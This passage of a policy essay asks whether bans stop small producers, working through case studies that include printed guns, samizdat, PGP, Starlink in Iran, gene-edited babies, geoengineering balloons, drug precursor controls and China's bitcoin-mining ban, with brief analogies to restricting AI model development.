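Gun kits came from companies that ATF could license and sue, but a person who downloads a gun file and makes the parts at home on a 3D printer never deals with the firearms industry. This makes printed guns harder to regulate, as AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons* points out.

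Police in twenty cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Everytown figures in WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). New York City's count rose from 33 to 123 in one year. These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of ghost guns in the ATF totals. Pucino said printed guns were spreading fastest where gun laws were strictest, which suggests that some people turned to printers because the laws had closed off easier sources. Police in those places may also look harder for printed guns.

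Every copy of a printed gun's design file is identical, but the guns vary with the printer, the material and the maker's care. Some do work. ATF examiners found that a pistol from the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin, who had been trading home-made guns for methamphetamine, functioned as a firearm. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The case stopped him and took away his printers, but the designs he had used stayed in circulation.

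### Why recovered guns are an imperfect count

The figures above count the ghost guns that police found and reported, which may not match trends in use. ATF attributes part of the steep rise to growing awareness among officers, who work for about 18,000 agencies and had to learn to recognise ghost guns. It also thinks police have recovered many more than they submitted for tracing. A rising count can therefore reflect more guns, better reporting or both, and better training could hide a real decline.

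The sample is also skewed. ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* warns that traced guns are not a random selection, that not all of them were used in crime and that many crime guns are never traced. A pistol that a hobbyist makes and keeps at home isn't counted. Because there is no record of sale, ATF says it is hard to know how many privately made firearms exist. The counts also respond slowly to a new law, since a gun built from a kit sold in 2021 can turn up at a crime scene years later.

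North Dakota shows how misleading the numbers can be. It reported 17 privately made firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two, overtaking Arizona. Nearly all of them must have been conversion devices, because the state's total for those was 980. A single large seizure or a change in reporting would explain this better than a sudden rise in home gunsmithing.

California's decline is more convincing than most because The Trace found that recoveries of guns with serial numbers stayed fairly stable there. Less crime or less policing should have reduced both kinds. However, the state's count of guns without serial numbers includes some old guns and some whose numbers criminals had filed off.

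### Forbidden books, typed at home

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Soviet dissidents circulated banned poems, novels, essays and news bulletins despite having very poor means of copying them. They reproduced the texts by hand or by typewriter, a practice called samizdat, or "self-publishing". The state owned the printing presses and kept photocopiers in locked rooms, under controls it lifted only in 1989, but private citizens could own typewriters. With thin sheets and carbon paper, a typist could make about five readable copies at once, and a few more if readers accepted faint ones.

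If each typist makes five copies and every copy reaches a new typist who does the same, the sixth round produces 15,625 copies without a printing press. But a typist who gets one word in a thousand wrong adds about a hundred mistakes to a 100,000-word novel, so copies from the sixth round would contain about six hundred. Readers could still follow the story, but they couldn't always be sure of the author's wording.

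The ban covered the content as well as the machines. "Anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" carried up to seven years in prison or a labour camp and five more of internal exile. A 1966 law made spreading "slander" against the Soviet system punishable by up to three years, and prosecutors didn't have to show that the accused meant to weaken the state. Nobody knows how many people took part in samizdat, because they had good reason not to keep lists. In December 1970 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, reported to the Party leadership that more than 400 political, economic and philosophical works had circulated in samizdat since 1965.

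The KGB was most successful against publications that needed steady work. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin on arrests, trials and prison camps, first appeared in April 1968. Readers with news told the person who had given them their copy, and that person passed it up the chain to the editors, so most contributors could not have named an editor. In 1972 the KGB began a wave of arrests. Two well-known dissidents broke under interrogation and publicly recanted, and officers threatened to arrest more people for every new issue. The bulletin stopped for about a year and a half. It resumed in May 1974 with several delayed issues at once and continued until 1983, when further arrests ended it after more than sixty issues.

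Imprisoning the writers could therefore stop them from producing new issues, at least for a while, but it did not remove the old ones from circulation. Many texts also went abroad, where émigré publishers printed them and Western radio stations read them to Soviet listeners. The broadcasts probably reached far more people than the typed copies did, but foreign governments paid for the transmitters, so samizdat wasn't purely the work of small groups.

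### A program that had already left the country

Digital files avoid the typists' problem of accumulating errors because computers can copy them exactly any number of times. In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an encryption program that let people with ordinary computers send messages outsiders could not read. He hurried it out because a Senate bill called on communications companies to make sure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. He gave the program away, and a friend put it on computer bulletin boards around the country.

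Americans were free to use PGP, but the law classed strong encryption as a munition and forbade exporting it without a licence. Copies of PGP still went abroad within days of its release. Customs began investigating Zimmermann in early 1993, and a federal grand jury heard evidence about whether he had broken the export law. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him, and did not explain why.

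By then users had spread the program too widely around the world for anyone to contain it. No one could count the users because copying a file leaves no central record. In 1995 MIT Press had also published the program's source code, the human-readable instructions, as a book. The export rules were more lenient for books than for disks, and readers overseas could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

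The copies were exact, so they also reproduced the program's faults, and fixing those took expert work. Zimmermann himself had designed the first version's cipher, the method that scrambles the message, and professional cryptographers soon found serious weaknesses in it. Volunteers in several countries helped replace it with a stronger one in 1992. Because they worked outside the United States, US export law did not apply to them.

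The investigation left Zimmermann with three years of worry and legal bills, and it may have discouraged other programmers. The export rules had a much clearer effect on companies. Through much of the 1990s, large American software firms sold foreign customers deliberately weakened encryption because they had products, offices and revenue to lose. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996 and relaxed the rules further in 2000.

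PGP was unusually easy to spread because it fit on a floppy disk and ran on computers its users already owned. An AI model's weights can be copied just as exactly, but a large model also needs expensive chips to run.

### Smuggled dishes in Iran

Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX, became available in Iran in 2022. Users need a clear view of the sky and a terminal, which is a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box. The service bypasses Iranian telephone and internet companies, so the government cannot block it by ordering them to cut it off. In the summer of 2025, after the June war with Israel, parliament made using Starlink a crime (WYSU, 2026).

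The number of Starlink terminals in Iran seems to have grown anyway. In mid-2025 The Jerusalem Post cited industry analysts who put it at about 20,000. By early 2026 the usual estimate was 50,000. heise online's *Iranian authorities confiscate Starlink terminals and arrest sellers* attributed that figure to the rights group Holistic Resilience, whose head, Ahmad Ahmadian, told Al-Monitor (2026) that there were more than 50,000 "for sure", so both reports rely on the same source. Another activist said only that there were "tens of thousands". Iran has about 90 million people, so 50,000 terminals would be one for every 1,800 people, although several households can share a connection.

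Users had help from a foreign state. In January 2026 the US government covertly sent about 6,000 Starlink terminals to Iran, according to officials cited in The New Arab's *US sent hundreds of Starlink terminals to Iran amid Internet ban* (2026). SpaceX also waived its fees for Iranian users. Private smugglers worked on a smaller scale. In May, The National's *Smuggling ring funnels Starlink into blacked out Iran, report says* (2026) described a member of one network who had sent in a dozen terminals since January, with money from Iranians abroad.

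Iran's penalties for illegal Starlink use are severe. New Space Economy mentions prison terms that can reach two years or more, The Jerusalem Post reports that the law allows for execution, and state-linked media warned in March that illegal use in wartime would bring "the harshest penalties", according to The National (2026). Yet police confiscated only 108 terminals in the nine months to December 2025, up from about 11 in the same period a year earlier. *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet* (Prinsloo and Newman, 2026) reported 46 arrests and the seizure of 139 devices, and official media later spoke of hundreds. If the estimate of 50,000 terminals is roughly right, even a thousand seizures would have removed only 2% of them. Iranian diplomats told a United Nations telecommunications board in November 2025 that the country was struggling to locate and disable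 the terminals, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026).

The government did more damage by disrupting the service and the supply of terminals. Ground News' *US Covertly Sent 6,000 Starlink Terminals into Iran* summarises reports that military-grade jamming and false GPS signals made connections worse. The price of a terminal rose to about $4,000, partly because the war closed a sea route that smugglers had used. Officials also blocked some users' bank accounts.

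Whether the ban worked depends on what the government wanted from it. During the shutdown of early 2026, Iran's internet traffic fell to about 1% of its normal level, so the authorities cut off nearly everyone. But protesters with satellite terminals kept sending out videos, and The Space Review's *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* concluded that the blackout "did not fully hold". To suppress news of the crackdown, the government would have had to silence nearly all of these protesters, because any working dish can send the same video to the world.

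Those dishes also all depend on SpaceX. Iran asked the United Nations board to make the United States and Norway, where Starlink has its international registration, block the service. If SpaceX agreed, all the terminals in the country would lose their connection at once, however well hidden they were. Zimmermann could not have disabled PGP this way, even under a court order, because the copies already on other people's computers worked without him.

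## What happened when startups and lone scientists went ahead without permission?

Aum's biologists had the wrong training, and David Hahn lacked money and uranium. Startups and professional scientists often have skill and money, so a ban has to stop them mainly by threatening punishment or cutting them off from customers and colleagues. Some have gone ahead and dealt with the regulators afterwards, while others have looked for a country where the work was legal.

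### Four satellites without a licence

Swarm Technologies, a Californian startup led by a former Google employee, Sara Spangelo, planned to connect devices in remote places through a fleet of tiny satellites. It needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to communicate with them. In 2017 it asked to test four, each a quarter of the size of a standard ten-centimetre "cubesat", according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. The FCC refused because it doubted that tracking systems could follow objects so small, and operators cannot steer around untracked objects. On 12 January 2018 an Indian rocket carried the four satellites into orbit anyway. The Verge (2018) reported that Spangelo later said she had expected to receive approval before the launch.

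Swarm could hardly have kept the launch secret, because its application was in the FCC's public files and launch companies publish lists of what they carry. Mark Harris, a reporter at IEEE Spectrum, compared the two and published the story on 9 March. The FCC had already noticed, and on 7 March it had shelved permission for Swarm's next test while it considered whether the company was fit to hold a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Don't launch these tiny satellites, the FCC said* (2018). The FCC order that settled the case says Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency discovered it, and then disclosed other unlicensed radio tests.

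In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. FCC commissioner O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone but expected the bad press to do so (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). He was right that Swarm could afford it. Two weeks before the settlement, SpaceX had launched three more Swarm satellites, this time with FCC permission (Fortune, 2018). A month after the settlement, Swarm announced $25 million in new investment. The FCC licensed a fleet of 150 satellites in 2019, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

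The shelved permission threatened Swarm more than the fine did, because Swarm had nothing to sell without a licence. Harris wrote at the time that Swarm's real test would be to convince the FCC that past mistakes should not end its future. Other space companies also had reason to disapprove, as The Space Review's *Suggestions for community response to an unauthorized commercial satellite launch* warned that such behaviour put the reputation of every space startup at risk. There is little sign that others copied Swarm. American slides published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs list only two later FCC satellite cases, both against much larger companies.

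The FCC had this power over Swarm because the company would keep needing its permission. A group that wanted to launch once, or to train one AI model and publish it, would have much less reason to care about its standing with a regulator.

### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He used CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point so that the cell's repairs change the sequence there. He wanted to make children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus usually needs to enter cells. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not.

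He Jiankui's project was small. Chinese investigators said it began in 2016 and enrolled eight couples, one of whom dropped out. A draft paper listed ten authors, most of them from his laboratory. Embryologists and fertility doctors also had to take part, though some of the doctors reportedly did not know what the team had done to the embryos.

Several American scientists, including former advisers, had heard of He Jiankui's plan or of the pregnancy months before the announcement. Some objected, but none is known to have alerted the authorities. He Jiankui intended to go public before long, and had hired an American publicist, prepared videos and given interviews to the Associated Press. MIT Technology Review published the news earlier than he had planned, after its reporter found the trial in a Chinese public register, and He Jiankui then put his videos on YouTube.

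A Chinese court tried He Jiankui behind closed doors and found that he had forged ethics board approvals, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reported that the court also convicted two colleagues from medical institutes in the same province and gave one of them a suspended sentence. The case revealed that a third edited baby had been born.

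The work was poor, and Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing expert quoted in Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), called the affair "genetic misadventures". The team had meant to imitate a natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, but produced different changes whose effects nobody had studied. One twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene, so she would have little protection. The data also suggested that the girls were mosaics, with different edits in different cells. The couples did not need gene editing to have healthy children, because clinics can already wash sperm to prevent infection.

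A small team with a willing clinic could break a worldwide taboo, but could not do the job well. The attempt failed if the goal was reliable protection against HIV, though it succeeded if the team only wanted to be first, since later punishment could not change that.

China's rules had already forbidden such pregnancies, but no criminal law specifically covered them, so prosecutors relied on a charge of illegal medical practice. China added a specific crime in 2021. The punishment seems to have frightened scientists elsewhere. A column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, described researchers who privately favour editing embryos but are mostly too timid to speak up. He Jiankui, however, has vowed to resume his work, according to Stein (2025). Some people even took the births as evidence of safety because no one has reported any problems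 with the twins, a researcher told Scientific American. That evidence is weak because outsiders have not been able to examine the children.

### The clone that nobody saw

The company Clonaid claimed to have cloned a human, but apparently had not. Raël, the leader of a religion that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, founded it in 1997. On 27 December 2002 its chief executive, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, told reporters in Florida that a cloned baby girl named Eve had been born the day before, but would not say where.

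Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, offered to arrange independent DNA tests, which could have shown within days whether the baby was a clone. He gave up in early January because Clonaid had not given the testers access to the family, and he said the story might be a hoax to promote the religion. Clonaid later claimed to have produced several more clones but never presented a child or a DNA sample.

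Clonaid's claim was implausible from the start. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep needed 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb, and nobody has yet shown that they have cloned a person. In 2001, American inspectors visited a laboratory that Clonaid used, and the company then promised not to attempt human cloning in the United States. Boisselier said the work had continued abroad, but the company did not disclose the laboratory's location, which gave it a convenient reason why no one could check.

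He Jiankui's claim was believable partly because he showed data, which other scientists could scrutinize. A group that claimed to have built a banned AI model would also be asked for proof, but could provide it more easily by letting people use the model.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

For several years after the Shenzhen trial, hardly anyone tried to turn embryo editing into a business. In 2025 several American companies did so openly. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a June 2025 gathering in Berkeley of about 100 scientists, investors and parents, where one speaker said a well-funded team could "probably get this done" in one to two years. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had just estimated that the necessary safety research would take well over a decade.

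American law allows privately funded researchers to edit embryos in a dish but blocks them from using those embryos to start pregnancies. It does this through a clause of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. The clause prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal for a clinical trial with edited embryos, and such a trial is illegal without the FDA's consent. If Congress failed to renew the clause, companies could apply to the FDA to run one.

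None of these companies has announced a pregnancy, and their plans have run well ahead of their results:

| Company | Announced or reported plans | Known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Correct serious inherited diseases; perhaps experiment in the United Arab Emirates | Raised about $30 million; research |
| Manhattan Genomics | Prevent thousands of diseases; get the American clause changed | Recruited scientific advisers; closed in March 2026 |
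| Origin Genomics | Continue that work, only in the United States | Tests on cells |
| Bootstrap Bio | Edit embryos, with intelligence as a selling point; perhaps test gene editing on adults in Honduras | No published results |

Preventive has denied working towards a baby and says it does only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. Manhattan Genomics closed because its founders fell out, not because a regulator intervened. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was still testing its method on cells in September 2026.

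The most advanced published work comes from a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University, which reported in June 2026 that it had corrected harmful variants of two genes in human embryos. The team used base editing, a newer method that swaps single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The researchers called clinical use premature. According to Zimmer (2026), the company Nucleus Genomics will pay for the next stage, when they will look for ways to avoid mosaic embryos.

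Mosaicism is hard to get around because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and the rest of the embryo may differ from them. The medical market for embryo editing is also tiny. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass one of 19 single-gene disorders to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can choose a healthy embryo without editing. A company that wants a large business therefore has to sell more than the prevention of rare diseases, and editing for traits like height or intelligence is much harder to defend to a regulator.

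It is too early to say that the ban has deterred these companies, because they might have nothing ready to implant even if implanting were legal. But the clause has at least blocked the normal route to patients, and the companies have spent part of their effort trying to change it.

### Balloons of sulphur dioxide

Make Sunsets, a two-person American startup founded in 2022, does climate engineering on a very small scale. It releases balloons of sulphur dioxide that burst high in the atmosphere, where the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight. Customers buy "cooling credits" of one gram each, and the company claims that each gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

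The founder, Luke Iseman, released the first balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government. After the press reported the launches, Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026) attributes this decision to the backlash. The company moved to Nevada within weeks. According to The Verge's *Geoengineering startup’s claim it got ‘OKs to launch’ from the FAA*, the company said American aviation officials had approved its launches there, but officials disputed this.

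Make Sunsets has since released more than 140 kilograms of sulphur dioxide from more than 160 balloons, according to SRM360's *Make Sunsets*. By the company's own calculation, that would offset, for a year, 140,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the world emits in about two minutes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree, released more than 100 million times as much sulphur dioxide. The company has broken a taboo but has not affected the climate. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports one researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

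American regulators have found Make Sunsets hard to stop. Congress has passed no law specifically on reflecting sunlight. A 1972 act requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it at least ten days beforehand, but the agency that collects the reports has no power to forbid the activity. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act. On its *Government Action* page, last updated that July, the EPA calls the amount of gas "extraordinarily low" and says it is reviewing whether it can halt the launches or needs new powers from Congress.

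Tennessee banned such releases in 2024, and Florida made them a felony in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues that bans like these also block responsible research.

Money may be a bigger problem for Make Sunsets than the law. The company took in $9,414 and spent $40,135 in one month, according to figures published by Green Prophet. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that it had 13 months of cash left in December 2026.

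### What investors and customers cost a startup, and what they give it

Startups are easy to find because they need investors, recruits and customers. An inspector could have found Make Sunsets, Manhattan Genomics and Swarm with a search engine. The EPA took its count of Make Sunsets' launches from the company's website, Manhattan Genomics publicised the names of its scientific contributors, and Swarm described its satellites to the agency that refused to authorise them.

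Investors and customers can also protect a startup. Investors pay for lawyers, who helped Swarm resolve an admitted violation with a fine and a compliance plan. Preventive's investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, who has publicly promoted embryo editing. Customers can become aggrieved voters if officials shut down a service they use. In the 2010s, Uber started taxi services in many cities without permission, then asked its passengers to lobby the officials who tried to close it down.

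Going ahead without permission works best when many people like the product and the penalty is a fine. He Jiankui had no paying customers, and his university disowned him once the news broke. Make Sunsets has had a little over 870 buyers, and its opponents include both environmental groups and the Trump administration's EPA. It has survived so far largely because no federal law clearly forbids what it does.

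An AI startup would probably have more supporters than either, since AI companies already employ lobbyists and serve many users. But it could rely on them only while the law was still in dispute. Because the Sanders–Casar bill also bans funding, an investor who might be willing to pay a startup's fines would risk prison by financing it. Startups would threaten the bill most before it passed, and afterwards if they could persuade Congress to weaken it.

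### Do bans simply move the work abroad?

People who oppose a ban often say that the work will just move to another country, and Make Sunsets is a good example. Mexico's announcement ended the company's launches there, and it then released far more gas in the United States. The move was easy because the equipment fits in a vehicle and the founders were going home.

In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy from an embryo with DNA from three people. The technique is meant to keep the mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from harming the child. The American clause on edited embryos also blocks this technique. Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have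 since used similar methods, and Britain has licensed them under supervision.

The other cases fit less well. Swarm used a foreign rocket, but the FCC could still punish it because its offices and intended customers were in the United States. O'Rielly said that anyone who wants to serve the American market has to follow the FCC's rules. He Jiankui broke the rules of the country where he already worked, rather than moving to escape a ban. The embryo-editing companies have talked about the Emirates and Honduras, but there is no public evidence that any of them has started a pregnancy in either place. Origin Genomics has promised to stay in the United States. A company could have moved in secret, and nobody would be able to count it.

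The existence of a permissive country seems to matter less than what a group would have to take there. Zhang did the difficult laboratory work at home and needed only to transfer one embryo abroad. An embryo-editing company needs years of research, and respected scientists may not want to be associated with a clinic that went abroad to avoid the law. It also needs editing tools that other people own. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and other important methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit changes that children would inherit.

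An AI startup that moved abroad to train a new frontier model would have to find chips, electricity and engineers there, much as cryptocurrency miners had to find new sites for their machines after China banned mining in 2021. If it only wanted to run or modify an existing model, it could send the weights over the internet and rent a small office.

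## Does controlling a scarce ingredient or machine stop small producers?

A government that cannot find every illegal project may still be able to control something they all need. This works best at a chokepoint, an essential input that few suppliers control. Enriched uranium was one for David Hahn. But governments guard uranium closely and hardly anyone buys it, so his failure is a poor guide to goods with a large legal trade and a profitable illegal use. Drug ingredients and specialised bitcoin-mining computers have both, and researchers have measured what happened when governments restricted them.

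### One ingredient, few suppliers

Makers of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, need an ingredient that drug companies also put in cold medicines. Making the ingredient takes a large, complex factory, so illegal producers have to divert it from legal trade. Over 18 months ending in 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons bound for drug cartels, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In mid-1995 the DEA also shut down two companies that had apparently supplied more than half of what illegal American producers used.

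In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) treated this sudden loss of supply as a natural experiment, comparing prices, purity, hospital records and arrests in California before and after it (The New Republic, *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*). The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Few other causes could have changed so many measures so quickly. However, they found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

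The shortage was brief. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who call the operation possibly the DEA's greatest success against the supply of a major drug. They attribute this success to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that the approach would work as well against cocaine or heroin.

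James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu reached a similar result in 2003 using hospital admissions in western states. Federal controls on the forms of the ingredient that large producers bought reduced admissions for a time, but a control aimed at the forms that small producers used had little or no effect.

### Fewer small laboratories, as much of the drug

Congress tightened the rules on the ingredient four times between 1988 and 2000, but each law left out some products. The first covered bulk powder but not tablets, and the later ones exempted medicines in blister packs. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that producers switched each time to whatever was still unregulated. Congress took three to five years to close each gap, while the market had recovered from the much larger shock of 1995 within months.

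From 2004 onward, 35 states restricted sales of the cold medicines themselves. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or locked up, limit how much each customer bought and, in most states, ask for identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. This design is stronger than that of the 1995 study, which could only compare one period with another.

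The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%. Discoveries fell by 32% among the smallest laboratories and by 54% among those a little larger. They also fell by 22% among the largest, but that could have been chance. Production capacity within a state fell by roughly a quarter. But the price did not rise, purity if anything improved, and workplace drug tests came back positive about as often as before. The drug test estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than a tenth.

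The likely explanation is that buyers turned to methamphetamine from elsewhere, mostly Mexico. The DEA estimated that small laboratories had supplied only 35% of the drug in 2004. So the state laws did stop many small producers, but larger ones replaced their output. The drug later became more common than ever. *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations* reports about 84,000 amphetamine-related hospital stays nationally in 2005, 55,000 in 2008 and 206,000 in 2015. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) says that most of the American supply comes from Mexico and that supply is high.

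Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that limits on the ingredient did not clearly reduce poisonings or arrests, and that organised crime and foreign dealers became more involved. Customers may simply switch to professional suppliers when amateurs cannot get around a control.

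### A shortage that lasted longer

Ingredient controls seem to have worked better against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that criminal groups make from chemicals they obtain largely in China. US deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate of fentanyl deaths had fallen by over a third, according to Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*. They think a fentanyl shortage explains much of the fall, and that restrictions on ingredients most likely caused the shortage.

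Their evidence is indirect but comes from several sources. The purity and amount of fentanyl seized by the DEA fell at about the same time as deaths. Drug users on Reddit began to mention shortages much more often in mid-2023. Deaths also fell in Canada, which gets its fentanyl ingredients from the same country but has a different drug policy, so changes in American treatment programmes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nabarun Dasgupta, a drug researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the link between supply and deaths is "not a straight line", because users had also adopted habits that protect them.

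Earlier controls on drug ingredients mostly had short-lived effects. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* reports that this decline has already lasted longer than many experts expected, although producers can still use other chemicals and methods. If the researchers are right about the cause, controls on ingredients can work for years when the country that makes them cooperates. Few countries have regulators who could enforce such controls on a large scale.

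### Two men in Kansas

In November 2000, authorities in Kansas stopped William Leonard Pickard and Clyde Apperson while they were moving a laboratory that made the hallucinogen LSD. Agents had earlier found it packed in boxes at a former missile silo. A dose of LSD is tiny, so one laboratory can supply much of a country, and there were very few. According to DEA (2003), the agency had only ever seized four complete LSD laboratories, and three of those involved Pickard and Apperson.

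The DEA says the arrests cut the availability of LSD in the United States by 95% within two years. Other evidence supports this claim. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, DEA arrests for LSD fell from 162 in 2000 to 94 in 2001, 26 in 2002 and 19 in 2003. David Nichols, a Purdue University chemist who studied such drugs, told Gizmodo that LSD "almost disappeared from the streets". Lloyd Johnston, who ran Monitoring the Future, a large annual survey of American school students, told Slate that a change in attitudes could not explain the drop. Students had in fact come to see LSD as less risky.

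The 95% figure is still weak because it comes from the agency that made the arrests, and nobody measured the supply directly. Arrests also depend on where agents look. Use was already declining before the arrests. Slate, quoted in Haacked's *Why is LSD use down* (2004), pointed to the end of the Grateful Dead's tours in 1995, because the rock band's concerts had put many users in touch with dealers.

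In Johnston's survey, the share of final-year students who had taken LSD in the past year peaked at 8.8% in 1996 and had fallen to 6.6% by the spring of 2000, some months before the arrests. It was still 6.6% in 2001, then fell to 3.5% in 2002 and 1.9% in 2003. The arrests therefore can't have caused about a third of the decline, but they are the best available explanation for most of the rest. Dealers selling off their stocks could explain the one-year delay. Even so, in 2004 about one in six American police forces described LSD as fairly or very easy to get.

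No one quickly replaced the two men the way new suppliers had replaced the companies that the DEA closed in 1995. Student use did not climb back above 3% until the later 2010s. Few people had the skill and contacts to take over, and LSD sold for so little that few dealers had a strong reason to try. But before police caught them, the two men and some helpers had apparently supplied a large part of a national market despite a strict ban. Pickard had already been to prison for LSD in the 1980s, and that had not deterred him.

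### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. People called miners keep its records using specialised computers that make trillions of guesses a second at a puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer first earns new bitcoins. The network's total guessing speed is called its hashrate. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses a second.

China once hosted most of the world's Bitcoin mining. Researchers at Cambridge University put its share at about 75% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The government began a crackdown that May and banned mining in June, partly because it feared financial risk and wanted to save energy. The ban applied to running the mining machines, so Chinese companies, which make most of the world's supply, could keep producing them.

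| Date | China's share of world mining | China's hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | – |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 |
| Early 2026 | 11.7% | about 125 |
| March 2026 | 12.0% | 120 |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 |

The figures up to January 2022 come from Cambridge. The later ones come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells equipment and software to miners. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gives the 14.1% estimate that the press widely repeated. ForkLog reported the two percentages for early 2026, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) gives the latest.

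The drop from 21% to 14% may be partly due to the different methods behind the two series. Miners usually join pools, which combine the work of many machines and share the winnings. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) relied on four pools that reported the apparent locations of their members' machines, based on internet addresses. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a method that combines pool data, trade in mining machines and the spread of the software that controls them.

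### Did mining in China really stop?

Miners can disguise their location by sending their traffic through a computer in another country. Cambridge's data show about 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country. Chinese miners had a strong reason to use this trick after the ban, so China's true figure was probably never zero. Finding or building hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines within a month would also have been very hard.

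Cambridge's own numbers support this. They imply that the world total rose by about 16 EH/s, from 121 in August 2021 to 137 in September. China's reported hashrate rose by 30 that month, so the rest of the world's must have fallen by about 14, even though miners abroad were adding machines. Nearly half of China's increase, at the least, probably came from machines that were already running in August under foreign addresses.

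Miners had a reason to stop hiding their location, since a distant relay slows the connection and costs them some revenue. In The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*, Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, said it was unclear how many miners had unplugged that summer, but that they now seemed "more comfortable sharing their location again".

The crackdown did switch off many machines, though. Analysts can estimate the network's total hashrate from how quickly it finds valid answers, wherever the machines are, so false addresses do not affect the estimate. The hashrate dropped to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had reached 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban.

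### Those who left and those who stayed

Much of the recovery took place abroad. By October 2021 the United States led in mining, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia (Rauchs, 2021), and American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since American mining had expanded by two thirds in the first half of 2021. Kazakhstan was a less reliable refuge. It had 18% of the world's mining in August 2021, but power cuts, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered miners followed, and by mid-2026 it was no longer among the top ten countries. Some of the miners who fled there probably had to move again.

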